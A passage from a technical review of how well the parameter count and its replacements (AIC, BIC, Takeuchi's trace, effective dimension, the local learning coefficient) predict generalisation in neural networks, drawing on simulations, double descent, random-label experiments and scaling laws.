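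*Neural-network-powered new-physics searches by predictive goodness of fit* (2026) points out that such networks violate every condition of Wilks's theorem, and that physicists use simulated reference data to choose the cap so that the chi-squared law holds. The test can still be usable because the simulations calibrate it. But the match with the parameter count comes from this tuning, so it is not evidence for the theorem.

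### BIC recovers the true network, but AIC does not

The parameter count does much better in simulations by McInerney and Burke (2022), in *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection*. Their true network has three inputs and three logistic hidden units, 16 parameters in all, and its output has Gaussian noise with variance 0.7. Ten further inputs are irrelevant. A stepwise search starts with all 13 inputs, chooses the number of hidden units, removes inputs and then fine-tunes both. It uses no weight decay and trains every candidate from five random starts. The results come from 1,000 data sets for each sample size:

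| Examples n | True network recovered, BIC | True network recovered, AIC | Median parameters, BIC | Median parameters, AIC | Median test error, BIC | Median test error, AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 43% | 0% | 16 | 144 | 0.86 | 2.29 |
| 500 | 85% | 0% | 16 | 144 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0% | 16 | 141 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

AIC's failure is informative because the classical chi-squared law predicts how often AIC should fail. With all 13 inputs, going from three hidden units to ten adds 105 parameters, so AIC prefers the larger network only if the nested likelihood ratio statistic exceeds 210. Under the classical law, this statistic has a mean of 105 and a standard deviation of 14.5.

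Part of the discrepancy would arise even without spare units. In a linear regression with the same parameter counts and an unknown noise variance, the mean would be about 182 for 250 examples, already close to the threshold. But for 1,000 examples it would be only about 117, and AIC still chose 11.4 hidden units on average. Poor fits of the three-unit network probably don't explain this, because BIC chose three units almost every time with the same search method. The most plausible cause is that spare units fit more noise than their parameter count suggests.

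Landsittel's formula for normal inputs gives a rough estimate of this effect, although it comes from binary outcomes and at most ten inputs. Seven spare units with 13 inputs would contribute 7 × 38 = 266. This exceeds AIC's threshold of 210 but is far below BIC's threshold of 725 for 1,000 examples. BIC can therefore select the right network even if the parameter count badly underestimates how much noise a spare unit fits. This agrees with Rynkiewicz's consistency theorem for bounded weights. McInerney and Burke impose no bound, but short searches from random starting weights probably seldom reach extremely steep units.

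They also tried replacing d in BIC with the generalised degrees of freedom or with the trace Tr(H⁻¹C). In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1,000 examples, BIC recovered the true network 98% of the time with the parameter count d, 2% with the generalised degrees of freedom and 1% with the trace. Both alternatives agreed with d when the number of hidden units was right but were smaller than d when there were spare units, so they weakened the penalty on oversized networks, where it was most needed.

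These low values seem to conflict with the high noise-fitting that Landsittel measured, possibly because McInerney and Burke perturb the outcomes only slightly before refitting. If a refit stays near the same local solution, it misses the jumps to a completely different direction that make the maximum large. The trace also requires inverting a matrix that is often singular when the network has spare units.

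The number of random starts used in optimisation has a large effect on model selection. With 1,000 examples, BIC recovered the true network in only 38% of runs with one start, compared with 99% with five. With 250 examples, using ten starts raised the rate from 43% to 68%. When training leaves a small network at a poor local optimum, a larger network can wrongly appear necessary.

McInerney and Burke also generated data from a polynomial with a squared term and a product of three inputs, which no finite network can represent exactly. The median network that BIC selected had 11 parameters for 250 examples, 43 for 500 and 57 for 1,000. More data justified more hidden units, so the number of spare units was not fixed.

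### With Bayesian averaging, AIC errs the other way

*Neural Networks and WAIC* reproduces an experiment from Sumio Watanabe's textbook on Bayesian statistics. The true network has two inputs, three logistic hidden units and a logistic output, without biases. For each of 20 data sets with 200 examples, the program fits networks with one to five hidden units by taking 50,000 sampling steps through the posterior. It keeps every tenth weight setting and averages the predictions of the resulting 5,000 networks. It compares the error on 10,000 new examples with AIC and WAIC, which accounts for how much the sampled predictions vary.

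Each hidden unit has three parameters, so AIC adds 3/200 = 0.015 nats per unit. Beyond three units, AIC keeps rising while the actual error levels off, and WAIC follows the actual error. AIC therefore penalises spare units too much here, whereas in McInerney and Burke's simulations it penalised them far too little.

The fitting method explains the difference, because Bayesian averaging partly cancels the errors that spare units cause under maximum likelihood. The AIC in this experiment adds d/n to the training loss of the averaged prediction rather than the training loss of the maximum likelihood fit. These two versions of AIC agree in large samples for a regular model, but they can differ considerably when the network has spare units.

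### Can the simulations test the log n theorem?

Fukumizu's log n theorem assumes one input, at least two spare units, unlimited weights and a fit that reaches the global maximum. Landsittel's simulations cannot test it because they keep n at 2,000 and use weight decay. With a fixed decay coefficient λ, the sum of squared weights is at most about W/(2λ), so even if W grew like log n, individual weights could grow no faster than √(log n). But Fukumizu's proof uses bumps whose width shrinks as a power of n, which requires weights that grow as a power of n.

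Comparing different simulations doesn't help much either. With two normal inputs, ten hidden units and λ = 0.01, the mean statistic was 47.0 for 200 examples and 49.8 for 2,000. The increase is in the right direction, but the proportion of positive outcomes also differed, and the weight decay rules out the mechanism in the proof. McInerney and Burke vary n without weight decay, but report which networks the criteria select, not the statistic.

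Fukumizu's 1998 simulation comes closest to matching the theorem's conditions. It used a network with one input and two hidden units, neither of which was needed to represent the true function. For each data set of 100 examples, Fukumizu trained the network from 30 random starts and kept the fit with the lowest training error. The error is almost flat around its minima, so training converges extremely slowly and the amount of overfitting still depends on when training stops.

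A real test would need unpenalised fits, a reliable global search and sample sizes spanning several orders of magnitude. As n grows from 100 to 1,000,000 examples, log n rises only from 4.6 to 13.8. A search that missed the best narrow bump more often as n grew could hide an increase of that size.

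## Deep-network experiments that change the number of parameters

The networks in those simulations had at most a few hundred weights. Deep image classifiers usually have more parameters than training examples, and none of the theorems about the likelihood ratio covers them. Experiments can still show whether the parameter count d predicts their generalisation gap, by measuring the gap as d changes or as something else changes while d stays fixed.

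### One network, true labels and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Two were convolutional networks (small versions of AlexNet and Inception), which apply the same filters at every position in an image. The other two were fully connected. These are the results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. The gap is the training accuracy minus the test accuracy, in percentage points:

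| Network | Parameter count d | d/n | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 24 | 49.5 | 88.7 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 28 | 23.9 | 90.0 |
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 33 | 14.3 | 90.2 |
| fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 35 | 47.6 | 89.5 |

All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was about 10%, which is chance. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels. So a single network's gap can lie anywhere between 14 and 90 points while d and n stay the same.

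Part of this contrast would occur in any model. In linear regression, the gap in squared error is proportional to the noise variance, and random labels are pure noise. Comparing networks trained on the true labels gives stronger evidence against the parameter count, because the data are identical. The three-layer network has only 5% more parameters than Inception but more than three times the gap, and the smallest network has the largest gap.

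The experiment counts against a possible defence of the classical picture, that training only ever reaches a small set of simple functions and the real complexity of these networks is therefore far below d. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the set were small, the networks could not have fitted random labels, and their training error would have been high. This argument applies to any complexity measure fixed before the labels are known, but not to measures that depend on the labels or the trained weights.

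Fitting arbitrary labels does not take an especially large network either. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can give any n distinct inputs any n outputs if it has 2n weights plus one per input dimension. They cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 2,352 pixel values, so about 102,000 weights would be enough. That is less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

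### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that as a network grows, its test error can rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern they called double descent. If the gap grew with d, enlarging the network beyond some point should make its predictions steadily worse.

Belkin et al. (2019) trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, using squared error. With 784 inputs, ten outputs and H hidden units, such a network has 795H + 10 parameters. The test error peaked at around 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. This equals the number of examples times the number of outputs, and is roughly where the network can first fit the training data exactly, which they call the interpolation threshold. Beyond the threshold, the training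 error is close to zero, so the gap between training and test error almost equals the test error, and adding parameters reduces it.

The training procedure also changed at the threshold. Below it, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, while networks above it started from random weights. When Belkin and colleagues repeated the experiment with random starting weights at every size, the results varied more, but double descent was still visible.

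They argue that a larger model contains more functions that fit the data exactly, including smoother ones, and that training tends to find the smoother ones. To illustrate this, they fit ten data points with a sum of randomly chosen ReLU units, training only the outgoing weights. Increasing the number of units from 40 to 4,000 reduces the scaled length of the fitted weight vector from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve looks smoother.

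Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended the experiments to deeper networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They varied the width of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, up to its standard size, and also varied the width of five-layer convolutional networks and of transformers, the architecture used in language models. The ResNet18s showed a clear peak in test error on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels corrupted. With clean labels, test error only plateaued on CIFAR-10 but still peaked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

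The peak did not stay at a fixed parameter count. More label noise, more training examples and data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images) all moved it towards larger networks. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. They propose that the peak occurs where this number is close to n. The definition depends on the labels and the length of training as well as on the architecture, which lets it account for two results that d and n alone cannot:

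- With the architecture held fixed, the test error of a large ResNet18 trained on noisy labels fell, rose and fell again as training continued.
- For some sizes of transformer trained to translate German into English, raising the number of training samples from 4,000 to 18,000 made the test loss worse, although d/n fell by a factor of 4.5.

Effective model complexity has limited use for prediction, because measuring it requires training the network on data sets of different sizes. Nakkiran and colleagues also call their hypothesis informal. They have no principled way to choose the cut-off for "nearly zero" error (they use 10%), and they do not know what determines the peak's width.

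Stopping training early often removes the peak, although it remained for ResNet18s on CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping may be why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Enlarging a network therefore does not always produce a peak. The evidence against the parameter count requires only that larger networks often have smaller generalisation gaps, whether or not there is a peak.

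### Does the second descent survive a different count?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examine the examples of double descent that Belkin and colleagues found outside neural networks, and argue that the plots put two different ways of adding parameters on a single axis.

This is easiest to see with decision trees, which split the training examples into groups called leaves and predict the average outcome in each leaf. A single tree trained on 10,000 MNIST digits cannot have more than 10,000 leaves. To raise the count further, Belkin and colleagues averaged several fully grown trees and counted the leaves of all of them. The second descent in test error begins exactly where they switch from growing one tree to averaging many. When Curth and colleagues varied either the number of leaves per tree or the number of trees and held the other fixed,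 the test error either followed a single U or fell and levelled off. By switching earlier, they could move the peak or remove it. They found the same with boosting, which fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

In linear regression on random features, the switch happens implicitly in the fitting method. When there are more features than the n examples, the method usually picks the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data perfectly. Curth and colleagues prove that this solution is equivalent to ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features, constructed without using the outcomes. Adding features improves those combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

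They then replace the raw count with an effective one. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes, so let s(x) be the vector of weights used for an input x. The effective number of parameters is

n × the average of |s(x)|² over a chosen set of inputs.

This equals d for ordinary least squares with fewer parameters than examples, evaluated at the training inputs. It equals n/k for a prediction that averages the k nearest examples.

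Suppose each fully grown tree predicts by copying the outcome of one training example. A single tree then has 10,000 effective parameters. If we average ten trees that copy ten different examples, each example gets a weight of 1/10. The effective number of parameters falls to 10,000 × 10 × (1/10)² = 1,000, even though the number of leaves grows from 10,000 to 100,000.

The effective number of parameters depends on which inputs it is averaged over. At the training inputs, it equals n for every model that fits the training data perfectly, as do the generalised degrees of freedom. The error of these models on new outcomes at the same inputs is also fixed, at twice the noise variance in regression, so a second descent cannot occur there. At new inputs, the effective number fell after the switch in all three examples. When Curth and colleagues plotted the test error against it, the curves folded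 back into a U shape.

This is convincing for trees, boosting and random features, but Curth and colleagues deliberately left the question open for deep networks. Even in their examples, the effective number is not a complete explanation, because it measures how strongly noise in the outcomes affects the predictions but not how well the model can represent the true function. Averaging more trees, for instance, lowered the error curves as well as shifting them towards smaller effective numbers.

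### How the parameter count ranked among 39 measures

A direct test is to train many networks and check whether those with more parameters have larger gaps. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values of seven settings: depth, width, batch size, dropout, learning rate, weight decay and optimiser. They stopped training when the loss reached about 0.01, so that differences in training fit would not reveal the gap. The architecture they describe implies roughly 0.5 million to 47 million parameters, so the classical gap d/n would range from about 10 to over 900 nats.

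They score each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the proportion of pairs of networks that the measure ranks in the same order as the gap, minus the proportion that it ranks in the opposite order. A perfect measure scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. They repeated the experiment on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data set). The parameter count scored:

| Pairs compared | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
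|---|---|---|
| differ only in depth | −0.909 | −1.000 |
| differ only in width | −0.171 | −0.048 |
| all pairs | −0.175 | −0.193 |

On CIFAR-10, the deeper of two otherwise identical networks had the smaller generalisation gap about 95% of the time. Five of the seven settings do not affect the parameter count, so the count scores zero on them. Its average score over all seven is −0.154, which ties it with a bound on the VC dimension for 27th of the 39 measures in the full CIFAR-10 results. Several measures based on the size of the weights scored lower.

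The difference between depth and width suggests that a higher parameter count is not a good predictor of a smaller generalisation gap either. In this architecture, doubling the width multiplies the number of parameters by about four, whereas doubling the depth multiplies it by only two to three. If the number of parameters itself reduced the gap, width should have had the stronger effect. Depth also changes the resolution at which the network processes an image. Every block of layers halves it, so a network with two blocks ends with an 8 × 8 grid and one with four blocks ends with a 2 × 2 grid. This lower resolution could be why deeper networks have a smaller gap.

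Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging over settings because a theory that fails badly for one kind of change can still have a respectable average. The parameter count's average of −0.154, for example, looks like a mild failure but hides an almost complete reversal for depth. In their own experiments on the same two data sets, none of the 24 measures they tested beat a coin flip in its worst case. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of adding training data, and d/n would also get that direction right. The effects of changing width and depth were hard to predict for all the measures.

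### Scaling laws: when the count does predict the test loss

In language modelling, the parameter count is one of the best predictors available. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) credits Kaplan and colleagues with establishing in 2020 that the loss follows predictable power laws in model size and training data. The 2022 work known as Chinchilla turned this into recipes for choosing both under a fixed computing budget. If n is the number of training tokens (the word fragments that the model learns to predict), the Chinchilla formula is

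test loss = E + A/d^α + B/n^β,

where E is the loss that no model can avoid and the other constants are positive and fitted to experiments. With α = 0.3, for example, doubling the number of parameters reduces the second term by 19%.

The relationship holds over a wide range of model sizes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that with rigorous tuning it extends down to models with a few million parameters, although extrapolating from them requires care. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the exponents can change with how the data are processed or how the network learns, and that even the power-law form may partly reflect how researchers fit the curves.

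The Chinchilla formula uses the parameter count d differently from AIC. In AIC, the training loss already reflects any gain from a larger model representing the data better, and the count enters only as a penalty for fitting noise. The Chinchilla formula does not include training loss. Its term A/d^α describes the gain from a larger model, and its data term B/n^β does not depend on d, so extra parameters never raise the predicted test loss. The predicted fall in test loss as d grows therefore neither confirms nor contradicts AIC's penalty.

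The setting where researchers calibrated the law also has very little gap to predict. The model sees each token only once, so its loss on the next batch, measured before it trains on that batch, is a loss on new data. With 20 tokens per parameter, the classical gap would be 0.05 nats.

Adding parameters helps less when data are scarce and the model trains on the same text repeatedly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited training to 200 million tokens and tuned the learning rate and number of passes separately for each model size. A tenfold increase in parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

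Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that the Chinchilla formula cannot represent this kind of overfitting. They propose

test loss = E + (L₀ − E) h/(1 + h), with h = a/d^α + b/T^β + c d^γ/n^δ.

Here L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, n is the number of distinct examples, and T is the total number of examples seen, including repeats. The last term of h grows with the parameter count and shrinks with the amount of distinct data. If γ and δ were both one and h were small, this term would add a loss proportional to d/n, as in classical theory. Bryant and Liu estimate the exponents from training runs instead of deriving them. When they extrapolated to more computation and more data, their formula was the most accurate on every published set of language-model results they tried.

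Adding parameters can therefore hurt as well as help, but how much depends on training. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises earlier work, including Bryant and Liu's, for using the same training settings at every model size, because this leads to poor recommendations. It also describes averaging several separately trained models as a promising way to use limited data. This adds parameters too, as averaging trees does in Curth and colleagues' examples, and the effect again depends on how they are added.

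### Why these experiments do not isolate identifiability

These results rule out the parameter count as a general predictor of the generalisation gap. Spare hidden units may be one reason, since a larger network is likely to have more of them. But making a network larger also changes d/n, the functions it can represent and how it trains, and any of these could change the gap.

Some of the same failures occur in models with no spare units. Belkin and colleagues found double descent in regression on random features, where the hidden weights are fixed and only the outgoing coefficients are trained. This model is identifiable if the features are linearly independent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) likewise shows double descent in a linear model next to a ResNet-18, and traces the phenomenon to about three decades before it recently became popular. Zhang and colleagues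 fitted the CIFAR-10 labels exactly with a linear model on features from 32,000 random filters, and its test error was only 17%. A model can therefore fit its training labels exactly and still make useful predictions without redundant or even trainable hidden units.

The random-label experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of identifiability, because it makes every hidden unit unnecessary while keeping the architecture and the number of training examples fixed. However, it also replaces nearly clean labels with pure noise, and the networks have at least 24 parameters per example. A better experiment would use far more examples than parameters and generate the labels from networks of different sizes with the same amount of noise, so that only the number of unnecessary units in the trained network varied.

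One could isolate the effect of training by inserting linear layers, each at least as wide as the layer before it. This adds parameters but no new functions, so the maximum likelihood fit makes the same predictions as before. If the generalisation gap still changed, the cause would have to be a change in which of the available functions gradient descent finds.

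## Deep-network experiments that test replacements for the parameter count

Networks with the same number of weights can have very different generalisation gaps, so a replacement for the parameter count has to depend on the data or the trained weights. Takeuchi's trace combines the curvature of the loss with the noise in its gradients, while effective dimension uses the curvature alone. The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks around a trained solution. All three take a lot of computation to calculate exactly in a deep network, so most of the evidence comes from approximations.

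### Takeuchi's trace in small networks

Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC) replaces the parameter count d with Tr(H⁻¹C), where H describes the curvature and C describes the gradient noise. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) tested TIC on deep networks in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, and knew of no earlier such test. To compute the matrices exactly, they shrank images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN to 7 × 7 grey pixels. They trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks, on 5,000 to 50,000 examples. Most eigenvalues of H were close to zero, so the researchers discarded those below a fixed fraction of the largest and inverted H on the remaining directions.

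The criterion tracked the gap closely across all these models, and much better than the trace of H alone. In a separate test on 2,000 SVHN images, using a network with one hidden layer, it was closer to the gap than AIC was, both when the width changed and when the share of random labels increased.

They also tried a substitute that takes less computation, the ratio Tr(C)/Tr(G), where G is the Fisher information matrix. They had found that C was roughly a multiple of G. If C = cG and G has rank k, then Tr(G⁻¹C), taken over the directions where G is invertible, is kc, while the ratio is c. (The paper gives the ratio as d times c, but the d cancels.) The ratio therefore reflects the noise level c but not the number of directions k.

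The main weakness of the test is that Thomas and colleagues computed the matrices on test data. Suppose a two-class network always gives its preferred class a probability of 0.99, and its output is equally sensitive to the weights at every input. The trace of G is then proportional to 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the trace of C is proportional to the mean squared error of the predicted probability. The ratio of the trace of C to the trace of G is 0.01 on training data where every answer is right, and 9.9 on test data where one answer in ten is wrong. The ratio rises because of the test errors, which also create the gap. Such a measure may help explain a gap, but anyone with the test data can calculate the gap directly.

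### Five thousand networks, up to VGG-16

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures. Their four data sets were MNIST, a shrunken version called TinyMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They argue that the criterion should work in the *neural tangent kernel regime*, where a network behaves as if it were linear in its weights. A very wide network can fit its training data while changing each weight only slightly from its starting value. If θₛ is the vector of starting weights, then throughout training

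f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θₛ) + ∇f(x; θₛ)ᵀ(θ − θₛ).

The function can still be highly nonlinear in x, but training amounts to linear regression on d fixed features, the partial derivatives of f at the start of training. For a network with one output, the kernel is the matrix K = JJᵀ, where each row of J holds the d partial derivatives for one training example. In this regime, K hardly changes during training. Naganuma and colleagues used the ratio d/n as a stand-in instead of measuring this change, and treated networks with a ratio of 2.5 or more as close to the regime. They acknowledge that a high ratio does not guarantee this.

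The exact matrices for ResNet-8, a small image classifier, would take up nearly 200 terabytes. Naganuma and colleagues therefore tried three approximations. The first keeps only the blocks of each matrix that belong to a single layer, the second keeps only the diagonal, and the third uses the ratio of the matrices' traces. On VGG-16, a convolutional network with about 134 million weights, the diagonal version took 13.3 seconds on one graphics processor and the trace ratio took 11.4 seconds.

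They also replaced H with G, which takes less computation, and stated that the two are equal in ReLU networks with the usual classification loss. In general, only the blocks within each layer are equal, because the second derivatives that link weights in different layers contain an extra term. The diagonal version and the ratio do not use those entries, so the error does not affect them.

The table gives Kendall's τ and Pearson's correlation between the ratio of traces and the gaps in each of the 15 settings. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. "Linear" networks have no nonlinearity between layers, and a skip connection adds a layer's input to its output.

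| Data set | Network | d/n | Kendall's τ | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMNIST | 2 layers | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| TinyMNIST | 3 layers | 0.02 | −0.44 | −0.77 |
| TinyMNIST | 3 layers, skip connections | 0.02 | −0.14 | −0.35 |
| TinyMNIST | 3 layers, linear | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| TinyMNIST | 3 layers, linear, skip connections | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| MNIST | 6 layers | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
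| MNIST | 6 layers, skip connections | 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| MNIST | 6 layers, linear | 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | 6 layers, linear, skip connections | 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| MNIST | small convolutional | 269 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 layers, linear | 8.7 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 layers, linear, skip connections | 8.7 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 3,358 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-8 | 123 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
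| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-8 | 123 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

All ten settings with d/n of at least 2.5 show a positive correlation. In the nonlinear networks with lower d/n, the correlation vanishes or reverses. The approximation explains only part of this. Using the full matrices changes τ from −0.31 to 0.38 for the two-layer network, but τ stays at −0.43 for the three-layer network without skip connections.

The settings differ in much more than d/n, so Naganuma and colleagues also varied the ratio within TinyMNIST. Training the three-layer linear network on 5% of the data raised d/n from 0.02 to 0.36 and τ from 0.24 to 0.62. Widening the nonlinear network with skip connections raised d/n to 13.9 and τ from −0.14 to 0.66. These results support a link between τ and d/n, but the kernel regime may not explain it. With 0.02 parameters per example, the classical formula predicts a gap of only 0.02 nats, and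 differences between such small gaps may be mostly chance. Using fewer examples or more weights makes the gaps larger and therefore easier to rank.

The networks in each row share an architecture and a training set but differ in settings such as learning rate and momentum. Their parameter count is constant, so it cannot predict differences in generalisation between them, and any positive correlation is an improvement. The correlations do not show whether the criterion can rank different architectures. They also rely on validation data for the matrices, which raises the same problem as the test data in the earlier study.

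TIC showed promise in one experiment, an automatic search for good training settings on ResNet-8. Using TIC to choose which runs to stop early kept the best run, whereas using validation loss kept the third best. Naganuma and colleagues also describe a 2026 benchmark by Nakai and colleagues, which compared over 40 measures across 10,000 training configurations. Measures based on information criteria often had negligible predictive power when training and test data came from the same distribution, but could become highly predictive when the distribution shifted.

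### Does the kernel regime make a network regular?

TIC assumes a single best weight setting and an invertible H. Naganuma and colleagues argue that the kernel regime provides both. They reason that the Fisher information matrix is invertible because it has the same eigenvalues as K, which is invertible. But the two matrices share only their nonzero eigenvalues. For squared error, the curvature matrix on the training data is JᵀJ/n, which has d rows, while K has n. If d exceeds n, at least d − n eigenvalues of the curvature matrix are zero, so it is not invertible.

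If the model θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ has a single training example with x = (1, 1) and y = 2, then K is the number 2, which is invertible. The curvature matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. For VGG-16, about 40,000 training images with ten outputs each give the curvature matrix a rank of at most 400,000, so at least 99.7% of the 134 million directions are flat on the training data.

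Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, prove that in Bayesian linear regression with n examples and d > n parameters, the posterior is as wide as the prior in d − n directions. Moving the weights in those directions leaves every training prediction unchanged.

Averaging the curvature over all possible inputs instead of the training set can remove some flat directions. In a ReLU network, it still leaves one for each hidden unit, because the unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output. Even an invertible average would not determine the error on new data. A linear regression with 400 parameters and 200 examples is regular, yet its perfect fits can have very different errors on new data.

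The loss has no unique minimum, so the initialisation determines which of these fits gradient descent reaches. In the two-weight example, gradient descent from weights (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while gradient descent from weights (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5). For the new input (1, 0), the two fits predict 1 and 1.5 respectively.

Invertibility comes from damping, which adds a small positive number α to every eigenvalue of H before inverting it. If H and C have the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues hᵢ and cᵢ, the damped trace is

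Σ cᵢ/(hᵢ + α).

When both matrices come from the same data, a direction that changes no output has no gradient noise either, so it contributes nothing. A direction with hᵢ = cᵢ = 0.001, however, contributes 0.09 if α = 0.01 and 0.91 if α = 0.0001, so the choice of α partly determines how many directions count. A penalty on the distance from the starting weights would justify this kind of damping, but then the penalty, rather than the kernel regime, would make the problem regular.

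Linearisation does restore some classical behaviour when data are plentiful. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that the posterior variance of linearised networks approaches the 1/n decline expected of identifiable models. That result applies as n grows, but the networks that Naganuma and colleagues place near the regime have between 2.5 and 3,358 parameters per example. The correlations Naganuma and colleagues found are useful empirically, but their theory does not explain them.

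### Effective dimension from curvature

Maddox and colleagues count directions by their curvature alone. If the eigenvalues of the Hessian H of the training loss are h₁, …, h_d, the effective dimension is

Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α).

Steep directions count almost fully and flat ones hardly at all, as in Moody's effective number of parameters. This measure is the damped Takeuchi trace with C = H. For deep networks, only the 100 largest eigenvalues were computed, using the Lanczos method, which avoids storing the whole matrix. Unlike the tests of TIC, these calculations use only training data.

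One experiment on CIFAR-100 varied the width of ResNet18, and another varied the width and depth of a convolutional network. Among networks with a training loss below 0.1, effective dimension had a Pearson correlation with the generalisation gap of 0.94 for the ResNets and 0.91 for the convolutional networks. As the ResNets grew wider beyond the double-descent peak, effective dimension and test loss both fell while the parameter count rose.

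The path norm, a much simpler measure, did about as well. It is computed by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output, squaring the products, adding them up and taking the square root. Its logarithm had correlations of 0.93 and 0.96, though Maddox and colleagues consider it harder to interpret and more sensitive to experimental details. A sharpness measure based on random changes to all the weights had correlations of −0.86 and −0.89, so two reasonable definitions of flatness can give opposite rankings.

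An effective dimension computed from 100 eigenvalues cannot exceed 100. Substituting it for d in the classical formula would give a predicted gap of at most 0.002 nats for 50,000 images. The effective dimension can rank networks, but it cannot serve as the parameter count in AIC.

Maddox and colleagues also checked whether flat directions affect predictions away from the training data. They trained a 2,181-parameter network on 1,000 examples to classify two-dimensional points. Moving the weights by half the length of the weight vector within the 500 flattest directions left every predicted label unchanged. A move about a hundred times smaller in the three steepest directions noticeably shifted the boundary between the classes. In this network, the flat directions were close to truly redundant, rather than having effects that the training set was too small to reveal.

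### Curvature depends on how the weights are written

Two weight settings can compute the same function and still have different effective dimensions. In the product model y = abx + ε with inputs of mean square one, the Fisher information matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, a² + b². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both represent the line y = x, but the eigenvalue is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second. With α = 1, their effective dimensions are 0.67 and 0.99. Rescaling a ReLU unit can also change the effective dimension without changing the function. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare only networks with the same parameterisation. Takeuchi's trace, computed without damping, avoids the problem because H and C change together.

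Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, instead define a local dimension as the number of significant dimensions of the Fisher information matrix. The matrix's exact rank does not change under any smooth, invertible change of parameters, and it is 1 for both versions of the line. But many eigenvalues in a trained network are small without being zero, so counting the significant ones requires a threshold, and the count then depends on the parameterisation. Sun and Nielsen use the local dimension to derive a measure of description length in which singularity can make a larger network simpler. The derivation offers a theoretical explanation of why large networks can generalise, but it does not test whether the local dimension predicts their generalisation gaps.

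Murfet and colleagues object to any capacity measure built on the eigenvalues of a degenerate Hessian, and cite work by Thomas and by Maddox as examples. The learning coefficient reflects the fourth-power growth of the loss around duplicate tanh units, which second derivatives cannot detect.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Edmund Lau and colleagues, in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate the coefficient λ(θ*) of a trained solution θ* by sampling nearby weights and recording how much the loss rises. The sampling density is proportional to

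exp(−nβLₙ(θ) − (γ/2)|θ − θ*|²), with β = 1/log n,

where Lₙ is the average training loss and γ sets how strongly the samples are held near θ*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (mean of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(θ*)).

To see why this works, suppose the volume with excess loss below t is proportional to t^λ. The excess loss among the samples then has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−nβt), whose mean is λ/(nβ). With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,620, so a mean excess loss of 0.01 nats gives λ̂ ≈ 46.

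The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, pulls the weights back towards θ* and adds random noise. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, but the sampler may need many passes through the data to converge. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out this problem and proposes estimating the local volume from a small number of samples instead.

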